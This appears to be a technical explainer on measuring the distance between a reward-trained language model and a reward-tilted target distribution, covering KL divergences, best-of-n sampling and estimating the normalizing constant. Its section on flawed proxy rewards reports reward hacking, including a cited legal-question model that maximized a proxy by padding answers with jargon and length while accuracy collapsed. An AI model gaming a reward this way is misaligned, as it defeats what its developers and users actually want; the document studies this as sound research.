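# Measuring how closely a trained language model matches a reward-tilted target distribution

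## The target distribution and what can be computed about it

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train a base model on a large body of writing, then train it further on feedback so that it produces more of the answers they want. The goal of much of this later training, even when developers never write it down, is a distribution called the reward-tilted target, in which each text's probability is proportional to its base-model probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, or reward. A trained model can earn high reward and still be far from the target, for instance by repeating one high-scoring answer when the target includes many. Measuring the distance takes care because the target's probabilities can be computed only up to an unknown constant factor, and there is usually no direct way to draw samples from it.

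### Text probabilities and rewards

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To generate an answer, a program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special token that ends the text. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn, including the end token. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) defines a language model's text distribution this way. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.4 as the first token and then gives the end token 0.5, the complete answer "Yes" has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Since the probabilities at each step sum to 1, the probabilities of whole texts also sum to 1 without further correction, as *Distributional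 Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman, 2019) points out.

A reward function r takes a text and returns a number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, that number usually comes from a second network, the reward model, which developers train to predict which of two texts a person prefers. For mathematics and programming tasks, it often comes from a checker that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

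Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that if training maximizes reward alone, the best possible model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and it would occur even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The common remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more practical reason for the penalty, which is that a model trained without it may exploit errors in the reward model.

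### Defining the target

Write a(x) for the probability that the base model gives to text x. For a graded reward, the target is

p(x) = a(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ a(x) exp(r(x)/β), summed over all texts x.

The temperature β sets how strongly the reward reweights the base model, with smaller values reweighting it more. The numerator, P(x) = a(x) exp(r(x)/β), is the unnormalized target. Z, the normalizing constant or partition function, makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each prompt has its own base-model distribution over answers and therefore its own target and Z. Korbak, Perez and Buckley read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and the target as the posterior.

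For a pass/fail condition that every text must meet, the factor exp(r(x)/β) becomes 1 for texts that pass and 0 for texts that fail. The target is then the base model conditioned on passing, and Z is the base model's pass rate on that prompt. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) stresses that this target preserves the relative probabilities of passing texts. If the base model finds a true sentence a hundred times likelier than a false one, and both pass, the target keeps that ratio. The paper also proves that, among all distributions that always pass, this one diverges least from the base model. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for a model's rare unwanted behaviors, where a response passes if it shows the behavior.

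With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the graded target converges to the pass/fail target as the temperature β approaches 0. This is because a failing text has exp(−1/β) times the weight of a passing text, and that factor approaches 0 with β. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) prove this convergence in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*.

The same example, small enough to calculate by hand, illustrates all the measures that follow. A prompt has four possible answers, A, B, C and D. The reward is 0 for A and B and ln 4 (about 1.386) for C and D. With β = 1, the reward multiplies the probabilities of C and D by 4 before normalization.

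| Answer | Base model a(x) | Reward r(x) | Unnormalized target P(x) | Target p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.3125 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.1875 |
| C | 0.15 | ln 4 | 0.60 | 0.375 |
| D | 0.05 | ln 4 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | Z = 1.60 | 1.00 |

The better answers, C and D, rise from a fifth of the probability to half, and C remains three times as likely as D. Halving β to 0.5 would multiply the probabilities of C and D by 16 instead of 4 before normalization, giving a target of 0.125, 0.075, 0.6 and 0.2. If only C and D could pass, Z would be 0.20 and the target would be 0, 0, 0.75 and 0.25.

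Korbak, Perez and Buckley emphasize the difference between choosing a target that does not capture what people want and approximating a sound target badly. Measures of closeness assess only the approximation. The choice of target is also open to dispute. In translation or summarization, one may care only about the single best output, and a critic could add that anyone who wants variety should include it in the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley reply that a full distribution also gives a usable measure of the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

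### Measuring the difference between two distributions

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions u and v,

KL(u||v) = Σ u(x) log [u(x)/v(x)],

which is the average, over samples from u, of how much more probable u makes a text than v does, on a logarithmic scale. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if u can produce a text to which v gives probability zero.

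The KL divergence between the trained model π and the target p depends on their order. The reverse KL, KL(π||p), averages over the trained model's samples and becomes large when the model produces texts that are unlikely under the target. The forward KL, KL(p||π), averages over the target's samples and becomes large when the model misses texts that the target produces. Xun and colleagues therefore treat reverse KL as a measure of realism and forward KL as a measure of coverage. KL(π||a) has the same form as the reverse KL, but it measures how far the trained model has drifted from the base model a.

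In the four-answer example, a model that always answers C has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.375), or 0.98 nats. Its forward KL is infinite because the target also produces A, B and D. With a pass/fail target, the reverse KL is infinite for any model that gives failing texts some probability. Kim and colleagues note that this includes every model trained by ordinary fine-tuning, which never brings a token's probability to exactly zero. Xun and colleagues avoid the infinite value by comparing only the texts that pass and reporting the pass rate separately.

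Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |π(x) − p(x)|. It runs from 0 to 1, and it equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of texts. Before any training, when π is still the base model, the example gives

- a reverse KL of 0.193 nats,
- a forward KL of 0.223 nats,
- a total variation distance of 0.30, which is the gap between 0.2 and 0.5 on the set of answers C and D.

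By Pinsker's inequality, total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence in nats, in either direction. Here the reverse KL gives an upper bound of 0.31, close to the true value. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small total variation distance, but the converse is false. A model that gives zero probability to one very rare answer can have a tiny total variation distance, yet its forward KL is infinite.

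### Why penalized reward leads to the target

The usual training objective is average reward minus β times the drift from the base model:

J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π||a),

where E_π means the average over texts from π. Nothing in this expression mentions a target. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, show in their Theorem 1 that one is there all the same. Substituting the formula for p(x) into the reverse KL gives

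KL(π||p) = E_π[log π(x) − log a(x) − r(x)/β] + log Z = log Z − J(π)/β,

and rearranging gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π||p).

The term β log Z does not depend on the trained model, so J can be raised only by lowering the reverse KL, and it reaches its maximum, β log Z, only when π equals p. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) does the same derivation for each prompt separately, which is the safer way to read it because Z differs between prompts. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out that any other model therefore falls short of the maximum by an amount proportional to its reverse KL from the target.

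In the example, the maximum of J is ln 1.6, or 0.470. The base model has no drift and an average reward of 0.277, so its J is also 0.277. This is 0.193 below the maximum, and that gap is its reverse KL. The model that always answers C earns the highest possible reward, 1.386, but its drift is ln(1/0.15) = 1.897, so its J is −0.511, which is lower than the base model's.

This result describes the optimum over all possible distributions. A real training run can reach only the distributions that its network can represent, and it stops after a finite number of steps. Some developers also set β to 0, which makes the formula for the graded target undefined and reduces the objective to plain reward.

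### What one can compute and what one cannot

P(x) is easy to compute for any given text. It is the product of the probabilities the base model assigns to the text's tokens, multiplied by exp(r(x)/β), where r(x) is the text's score. The ratio of two texts' target probabilities is just as easy to compute, because Z cancels. In the example, C is 0.60/0.50 = 1.2 times as likely as A under the target, and calculating this doesn't require B or D.

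Z is a sum over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10^234 texts of 50 tokens. Some sums this large have shortcuts, but *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that this one has no general shortcut unless a whole class of apparently intractable counting problems is easy. The proof needs only the condition that the text be exactly L tokens long. It uses a model that first writes random bits, which assign true or false to the variables of a logical formula. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the text ends at once; if not, the model writes one more token before ending. When L is the shorter length, Z is the number of satisfying assignments divided by the number of all assignments, so a method that computed Z exactly could count the solutions of any such formula. The proof rules out a general method for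 exact values but not for estimates, which a later section covers.

Sampling from the target token by token requires the same sum of reward-weighted probability, taken at each step over all the continuations of each possible next token. Kim and colleagues give the example of banning the word "malaria". Deleting the word from the options whenever it comes up ensures that every text passes, but the texts do not follow the target. The target also lowers the probability of earlier phrases that tend to lead to the word, such as a remark about mosquitoes and the risk they bring. The researchers measured the effect for the opposite rule, which requires a 30-token text to contain "amazing". A sampler that forced the word in as the last token if it had not yet appeared had a forward KL of 6.06 from the target. Models that they had fine-tuned for the task, with failing texts discarded, all had a forward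 KL below 3.

Some targets do allow exact sampling. If the condition is that a text begin with certain words, one can start from those words and let the base model continue. For a pass/fail target, one can draw samples from the base model and discard those that fail, but this is slow when few pass.

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) explain in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* that one can sample from the trained model and compute the probability it gives to any text, but can compute only an unnormalized score for the target. J(π) can therefore be estimated from the trained model's own samples without Z. This is enough to rank two models trained for the same prompt and reward by reverse KL, but measuring how far either one is from the target also requires an estimate of log Z.

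### Why some gap is to be expected

More training will not always make a model match the target. Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP (the standard conjecture that some problems with quickly checkable solutions cannot be solved quickly), there are efficient base models and efficient pass/fail checks for which no efficient next-token model equals the target. In their construction, the base model writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and the check accepts only correct solutions. A next-token model that matched this target exactly would give a puzzle positive probability if and only if the puzzle had a solution. Computing that probability would therefore be a quick way to decide whether a given puzzle is solvable, which would contradict the conjecture.

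The theorem rules out an exact match but does not give the size of the remaining gap. In *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) study approximate sampling using one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. A text that gives f(x) and then x is hard to generate from left to right, even approximately, but easy to generate if x is chosen first. Such texts form a simple pass/fail target in which the base model writes two random strings and a pair passes only if the first string is f of the second. Cao and Vempala give a more familiar example, a prompt that asks for the prime factors of a large number.

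These are deliberately constructed worst cases, so they do not settle how large the gap is for summaries or chat replies. That gap has to be measured, and the choice of measure matters. Go and colleagues point out that every divergence is minimized at the target if the trained model can match it. When it cannot, the closest model may depend on which divergence is used.

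## Expected reward against drift from the base model

Developers who train a model on feedback usually track the average reward of its samples and its drift from the base model, KL(π||a). They can estimate both from the trained model's own samples (a later section covers how to estimate drift well). A model with high reward and low drift looks like a success, and developers usually compare training methods by plotting reward against drift. Average reward alone gives very little information about how close a model is to the target. Reward and drift together determine the reverse KL, but only once log Z is known.

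### Equal reward, different distributions

In the four-answer example, the target puts half its probability on C and D, so its average reward is half of ln 4, or 0.693. A trained model that gives A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.05, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.45 also puts half its probability on C and D, so it has the same average reward. However, the target makes C three times as likely as D, while the trained model makes D nine times as likely as C. The trained model has drifted 1.00 nats from the base model, compared with only 0.22 nats for the target.

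The reverse KL picks up the difference. Rearranging the previous section's formula for J(π), from Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, gives the reward–drift identity,

KL(π||p) = KL(π||a) − E_π[r]/β + log Z.

For the model above, it gives 1.001 − 0.693 + 0.470 = 0.778 nats, which matches the direct sum over the four answers.

The most extreme case is training on reward with no drift penalty. Always answering C, always answering D, and every mixture of the two earn the maximum reward of 1.386. Among these models, the mixture that keeps C three times as likely as D has the lowest drift, 1.61 nats, and the lowest reverse KL from the β = 1 target, 0.69 nats. Always answering D has the highest values, 3.00 and 2.08 nats. Reward alone does not distinguish these models, so which one results depends on incidental details of training. Any drift penalty, however small, favors the three-to-one mixture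 among these models, and this mixture is the limit of the target as β approaches 0.

When a single text has the highest score, even that limit is the distribution collapse described earlier. Korbak, Perez and Buckley write that a more thorough search during training would not prevent the collapse. They cite studies of translation, summarization, story generation and code in which training for reward made samples less fluent and less varied.

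### The best attainable curve

A reward–drift plot puts drift on the horizontal axis and average reward on the vertical axis. Each model is one point, and the base model sits at zero drift. As β falls from infinity toward 0, the tilted distributions trace a rising curve, which for the four-answer example runs through these points:

| β | Probability of C or D | Average reward | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
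| ∞ (base model) | 0.20 | 0.277 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.462 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.223 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.109 | 0.832 |
| approaching 0 | 1.00 | 1.386 | 1.609 |

No distribution can lie above this curve, and the identity gives a short proof. Apply it to the target itself, whose reverse KL is zero, and subtract the result from the identity for any model with the same average reward. The reward terms and log Z cancel, leaving

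KL(π||p) = KL(π||a) − KL(p||a).

The left side cannot be negative, so no model can reach a given average reward with less drift than the tilted distribution with the same average reward. A model exactly on the curve must be one of the tilted distributions, though possibly with a different β than its developers intended.

The same equation shows that a model's horizontal gap from the curve, its extra drift at equal reward, is the reverse KL from the tilted distribution with the same average reward. For the model above, the gap is 1.001 − 0.223 = 0.778 nats. The vertical gap, the difference in reward at equal drift, is easier to explain to a user but is not a divergence. With 1.00 nats of drift, a tilted distribution could have an average reward of 1.19, about 0.49 more than this model's.

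Usually the target has a fixed β and a different average reward from the model. In that case, the model's reverse KL can be found from the line of slope β that touches the curve at the target. It equals the model's vertical distance below this line, divided by β. The same point therefore has a different reverse KL for each target. For example, the same model is 0.78 nats from the β = 1 target and 1.00 nats from the β = 0.5 target.

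The line meets the vertical axis at β log Z, so drawing it requires knowing Z. Adding 5 to every reward changes neither the target nor any model's distance from it, because the extra factor cancels in the normalization. But every point on the plot moves up by 5, and log Z rises by 5/β, so the line moves up by 5 too. A reward of 5.693 at 1.00 nats of drift is then no better or worse than 0.693 was before. Reward models trained on comparisons can be shifted in this way because the comparisons fix only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. The curve is no easier to draw than the line, because plotting it requires the average reward of the tilted distributions, which usually cannot be sampled.

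The curve's shape depends on how rewards are distributed under the base model. If they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, tilting shifts the distribution without changing its width, and expected reward rises by exactly σ√(2 × drift). Korbak, Perez and Buckley mention a finding that reward grew roughly with the square root of drift throughout one laboratory's training runs, and say their Bayesian account does not yet explain it. Normally distributed rewards would produce this pattern whether the model stayed near the curve or a constant fraction below it, so the pattern is not evidence that training tracks the target.

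### Uniform rewards and best-of-n sampling

The problem can be solved completely when rewards under the base model are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows how to get such rewards by replacing each answer's reward with the probability that it beats a fresh answer from the base model. This preserves the order of the answers, and the new rewards are uniform as long as no single answer has much probability. The model's average new reward is its win rate against the base model. However, the replacement changes the target distribution, because tilting depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order.

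For uniform rewards the normalizing constant has a closed form,

Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1),

and the tilted distribution's average reward is 1/(1 − exp(−1/β)) − β. An average of 0.8 requires β of about 0.208, which makes log Z about 3.224 and the drift about 0.617 nats.

A popular way to get the same average without training is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. For uniform rewards, the average is n/(n + 1) and the drift is log n − (n − 1)/n. Best-of-4 therefore averages 0.8 at a drift of 0.636 nats. That is 0.019 nats more than the drift of the tilted distribution, and because the average rewards are equal, this difference is also the reverse KL from best-of-4 to the tilted distribution.

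In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues come closer to the tilted distribution by making the number of draws random. Their best-of-Poisson method draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with the result as n. When rewards are uniform on [0, 1], the returned reward u has probability density (μu + 1)exp(μ(u − 1)), which is the exponential shape of a tilted distribution multiplied by a slowly growing factor. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that the method's drift from the base model exceeds that of the tilted distribution with the same average reward by at most 0.007 nats.

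| Method (average reward 0.8) | Average number of draws | Drift (nats) | Reverse KL from the tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution, β = 0.208 | – | 0.6169 | 0 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 3.67 | 4.67 | 0.6175 | 0.0007 |
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.6363 | 0.0194 |

These small gaps depend on the rewards being uniform. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) shows that, when no two answers tie, best-of-n is an exponential tilt of the logarithm of an answer's rank (the share of base-model answers that score no higher) instead of its reward. It matches the reward-tilted distribution only if the reward rises in proportion to that logarithm. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves an equivalent condition, that the cumulative distribution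 of the rewards must be an exponential curve that stops at a maximum.

The paper also studies long texts whose tokens come from a Markov chain and whose reward is a sum over neighboring tokens. If the number of samples n grows exponentially with the length of the text, the KL divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted distribution goes to zero. But the divergence for the whole text can still grow, and nobody can draw that many samples for a text of ordinary length.

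Best-of-n can drift much further than necessary for a given average reward when ranking represents the rewards poorly. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three answers, whose probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-2 has an average reward of 0.145 at a drift of 0.084 nats. The tilted distribution reaches the same average at 0.041 nats, about half the drift. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, not the gaps between them, so some of its drift comes from favoring the middle answer, which is hardly better than the worst. It comes close to the tilted distribution's curve only at about n = 50.

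Soft best-of-n, the remedy in the same paper, also draws n answers but picks one with probability proportional to exp(r(x)/β). With one draw it is the same as the base model, and as n grows it approaches the target for the chosen β. The paper proves that its forward KL is at most log(1 + c²/n), where c is the standard deviation of exp(r(x)/β) under the base model divided by its mean. This bound shrinks as 1/n. For rewards between 0 and 1, a bound on the relative shortfall in average reward also shrinks as 1/n. A small β reweights answers aggressively and makes c large, so it requires many more draws.

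In the four-answer example, c² is 0.5625, so the bound with four draws is 0.13 nats. The exact forward KL is 0.029 nats, because soft best-of-4 puts 0.38 of its probability on C and D where the target puts 0.50. The paper presents 1/n as the best possible rate in general, but here the exact error falls faster, to roughly a quarter of its value with each doubling of n, and is 0.007 nats with eight draws. A variant, *ExpBoN* (September 2026), has a stronger guarantee that the shortfall in average reward shrinks exponentially with n. Its drift also converges to the target's, so by the reward–drift identity its reverse KL must go to zero.

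For best-of-n points on published plots, researchers often compute the drift from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n instead of measuring it. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* notes that later proofs showed the formula to be only an upper bound. This bound can be far too high when answers tie in reward. In the four-answer example, best-of-3 puts 0.488 of its probability on C and D and keeps C three times as likely as D, so it lies exactly on the best attainable curve, at β of about 1.04. Its true drift is 0.21 nats, but the formula gives 0.43, which would place it well below the curve on a plot.

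### An earlier plot with a different reference

A plot can look like this one but measure something else. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, includes experiments, first published with colleagues in 2023, on using feedback from the start of training. The researchers trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. The three tasks were to avoid offensive text, to avoid personal information, and to follow a style guide for Python code. An automatic scorer rated the training text in pieces, and the researchers compared ordinary training with five ways of using the scores. The most successful was conditional training, which puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code during training and then has the model generate text after the "good" marker.

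The researchers used the same scorer to rate 4,096 samples from each model. They plotted the average misalignment score, where higher is worse, against the model's KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI had trained on ordinary text. For code, they used a 12-billion-parameter code model as the reference instead. Conditional training cut the toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and gave the best overall trade-off between misalignment and divergence. Discarding documents that scored poorly also reduced misalignment, but on two of the three tasks it moved the models further from the reference than any other method did.

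The researchers used divergence from GPT-3 as a proxy for general ability, and it detected the worst failures, such as repetitive text. It does not measure distance from a reward-tilted target, because models trained from scratch have no base model to drift from and GPT-3 was not tilted toward good scores. The researchers also averaged over GPT-3's samples, so they measured the forward divergence, KL(GPT-3||π).

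Even with the base model as the reference, the measure would rank the untouched base model above a perfect copy of the target. In the four-answer example, KL(a||π) is zero for the base model and 0.193 nats for the copy. Korbak acknowledges a related bias toward models trained, like GPT-3, without any constraint on their output. The two axes also described slightly different distributions, because the researchers drew the samples for the misalignment score with settings that favor likely tokens but computed the divergence from the models' unaltered probabilities. The reward–drift identity therefore does not apply to these plots, and their "frontier" is just the set of tested models that no other tested model beat on both measures.

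### When the reward is a flawed proxy

So far we have assumed that the reward is correct. In practice, it is a computable proxy for what people want, and a model can perfectly match the target distribution defined by that proxy while doing badly by what people actually want.

Suppose that the reward model scores C too highly in the four-answer example, and that people dislike C as much as they like D, so its true reward is −ln 4. A model that matches the reward model's β = 1 target has a reverse KL of zero to that target, but its average true reward is −0.35, worse than the base model's −0.14. The target defined by the true rewards has probabilities of about 0.48, 0.29, 0.04 and 0.19. Training the model to match the reward model's target perfectly moves it further from this true target, from the base model's reverse KL of 0.18 nats to 0.61.

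An imperfect proxy does not always do such damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is wrong by the same constant for every text, which still ranks all texts correctly and causes no decline in best-of-n sampling. The harm depends on how the errors relate to the texts that the reweighting favors. As β falls, the average true reward under the tilted distribution rises while the proxy and the true reward have positive covariance under that distribution, and falls when the covariance is negative. If a proxy separates bad answers from ordinary ones but misjudges the very best, lowering β will therefore raise the average true reward at first and later reduce it.

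Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n, best-of-Poisson and tilted distributions, the true average either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This leaves four possible patterns:

- steady improvement,
- improvement followed by decline,
- decline followed by improvement,
- decline from the start.

The pattern that has received the most attention is improvement followed by decline, known as over-optimization or reward hacking. The theorem titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" guarantees only that the true reward changes direction at most once, which makes the best setting easy to find for anyone with some true scores to calibrate against.

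To test this, Khalaf and colleagues used a standard design in which a strong reward model, called the gold model, serves as the true standard. They trained much smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, reversing a quarter of the labels in some runs, and selected among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In runs where over-optimization occurred, the gold reward of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew. Soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature reached the peak and stayed there. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best choice was to use the base model unchanged.

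Experiments with trained models cannot easily separate errors in the proxy reward from errors in fitting the model to the proxy's target distribution. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) come close to isolating the proxy's errors in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts from a base model and weighted each answer according to the proxy's tilted distribution. The weighted answers match the target exactly within this pool, so there is no error from training a model to fit it. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the gold model had 70 billion parameters.

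The best gold reward across settings grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This fitted exact tilting and best-of-n almost equally well, with R² of 0.991 and 0.992 respectively for the smallest proxy. Exact tilting matched the proxy's target by construction, so its limit must come from the proxy. The evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact form. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, and slightly better with noisy labels, but the square root of the logarithm fitted clearly better for the two larger proxies.

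Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit in a simplified model with bell-shaped true rewards. The gain in true reward is at most σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2sM)}), where K is the drift, M the number of comparisons and s the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the braces gives the square-root curve for a perfect reward, and the second gives a ceiling that depends on the data. Once K exceeds the second term, more drift does not raise the limit. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this threshold by only about ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A developer with a fixed dataset therefore has reason to choose β according to the quality of the proxy, since closely matching the target for a much smaller β would add drift without raising the limit.

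The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines at high drift for direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without training a separate reward model. But drift alone does not predict these declines. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* points out that two ways of selecting answers can have the same drift but different gains in human ratings.

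In an extreme case from *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding citations, legal jargon and length but not correct answers. With a penalty coefficient of 0.02, the target nominally multiplies a text's weight by e^50 for every extra point of reward, although the training algorithm also rescales rewards within each group of samples, which changes the effective temperature. The smoothed proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 0.500 to 0.072. Accuracy fell almost entirely because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90% to 11%. Responses had grown to fill the 256-token limit, which cut off the answer line at the end. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had also learned to avoid giving a definite answer.

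They also tracked a true reward during training, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. Its average stayed close to zero throughout. The original model answered most questions and was right only slightly more than half the time, so its gains and losses nearly canceled out, while the trained model mostly gave no answer and so scored 0. Even the true reward therefore had almost the same average for two very different distributions.

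## Estimating the normalizing constant

Computing the reverse KL from the reward–drift identity requires log Z, and Z is a sum over too many texts to list. Importance sampling replaces the sum with an average over a limited number of texts. This estimate of Z is right on average, whatever distribution the texts come from, but a single run can miss a large part of Z without any sign of the error. The trained model then looks closer to the target than it is.

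### Importance sampling step by step

The method needs a proposal q, a distribution that one can sample from and whose probabilities one can compute. It has three steps:

1. Draw n texts from q.
2. For each text, compute the importance weight P(x)/q(x).
3. Average the weights. The average is the estimate of Z.

It works because multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

Z = Σ P(x) = Σ q(x) · P(x)/q(x) = E_q[P(x)/q(x)].

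A text that q rarely produces gets a large weight, which compensates for how seldom it is sampled. The proposal must be able to produce every text the target can produce, or the estimate will miss part of the sum.

If the base model is the proposal, the weight is exp(r(x)/β). In the four-answer example, the weight is 1 for A and B and 4 for C and D. If four draws give A, C, B and A, their weights are 1, 4, 1 and 1. The estimate of Z is the average of these weights, 1.75, while the true value is 1.60.

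The estimate is unbiased, so its expected value is exactly Z even with a single draw. Its logarithm is biased low, because the logarithm falls more when the estimate is too low than it rises when the estimate is too high by the same amount. With four draws from the base model, the estimate can be 1, 1.75, 2.5, 3.25 or 4, depending on how many draws are C or D. Its expected value is 1.60, but the expected value of its logarithm is 0.402, while ln 1.6 is 0.470. With one draw, the size of the bias equals the reverse KL from the proposal to the target, here 0.193. With many draws, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

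The reverse KL is log Z minus J(π)/β, so its estimate has the same bias. With J known exactly and Z estimated from four draws, the base model's estimated reverse KL would average 0.125 nats instead of the true value of 0.193. Averaging over a thousand prompts would reduce the random error but not the bias.

The estimate is more precise when the weights vary less. Its variance divided by Z² is χ²(p||q)/n, where χ²(p||q) is the chi-squared divergence, the average over q of (p(x)/q(x) − 1)². When the proposal q equals the target p, the divergence is zero, every weight is P(x)/p(x) = Z, and one draw gives the exact answer. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because computing p(x) requires Z, but a proposal close to the target gives nearly the same precision.

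### Choosing the proposal

The base model is the simplest distribution to sample from, because the weights depend only on the rewards of the samples. If rewards have a maximum, the weights do too, but it can be very high. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a text with reward 1 has e^10, or about 22,000, times the weight of a text with reward 0, so a few rare texts can make up most of Z.

A well-trained model should be closer to the target and therefore a better proposal. Physicists use the same idea. In *Multilevel Plaquette-Space Sampling for Lattice Gauge Theories with Local Constraint Solves*, Singha, Finkenrath and colleagues (2026) train a generative model of quantum fields by minimizing the reverse KL to a target with an unknown Z. The model gives exact probabilities for its own samples, so importance weights can correct its errors.

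The table compares four proposals for the four-answer example. The lopsided model is the one from the previous section that has the same average reward as the target.

| Proposal (A, B, C, D) | Weights | χ²(p‖q) | Draws for a 5% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05) | 1, 1, 4, 4 | 0.563 | 225 |
| Well-trained model (0.35, 0.20, 0.34, 0.11) | 1.43, 1.50, 1.76, 1.82 | 0.010 | 5 |
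| Lopsided model (0.05, 0.45, 0.05, 0.45) | 10, 0.67, 12, 0.44 | 3.88 | 1,550 |
| Target | 1.6 for every answer | 0 | 1 |

Training can thus make a model a much better proposal than the base model or a much worse one.

The average weight is Z for every valid proposal, so one can pool samples from all stages of training to estimate Z. Korbak and colleagues do this while training a small GPT-2 model toward an explicit target. Their proposal starts as the base model. At each iteration, they estimate Z from a batch of the proposal's samples and add the result to a running average. They replace the proposal with the current trained model whenever the trained model has a lower estimated forward KL. Go and colleagues sample from the current model throughout and update the running average after every text. In a test that required texts to contain the word "amazing", their estimates converged to the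 true Z.

Pooling early and late samples with equal weight can increase the variance of the estimate. Averaging an estimate from 1,000 base-model draws with one from 1,000 draws of the well-trained model in the table gives 14 times the variance of the well-trained model's estimate alone. However, the base-model draws may contain texts that the later model no longer produces. Pooling also works best for a single target, because in a chat model every prompt has its own Z, and samples for one prompt don't help estimate Z for another.

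### How many samples are needed

The most useful general answer comes from Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*. Write L for KL(p||q), the divergence of the target from the proposal. Their theorem has two halves, which for an estimate Ẑ of Z read as follows. If n = exp(L + t) with t ≥ 0, then

E|Ẑ/Z − 1| ≤ exp(−t/4) + 2√Pr[log(p/q) > L + t/2].

If n = exp(L − t), then for any δ between 0 and 1,

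Pr[Ẑ ≥ (1 − δ)Z] ≤ exp(−t/2) + Pr[log(p/q) ≤ L − t/2] / (1 − δ).

The probabilities on the right are over texts from the target, and L is the average of log(p/q) over those texts. When log(p/q) is close to L for nearly all of them, the probabilities are small, and about exp(L) samples are necessary and sufficient. That is about 150 samples when L is 5 nats, 22,000 when it is 10, and 485 million when it is 20. If the proposal is the base model, L is the target's divergence from the base model. A target that diverges from the base model by 0.05 nats per token reaches 10 nats after 200 tokens.

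With too few samples, the estimate of Z is usually too low. Most of Z comes from texts that the proposal has not yet produced, so the average omits their large weights.

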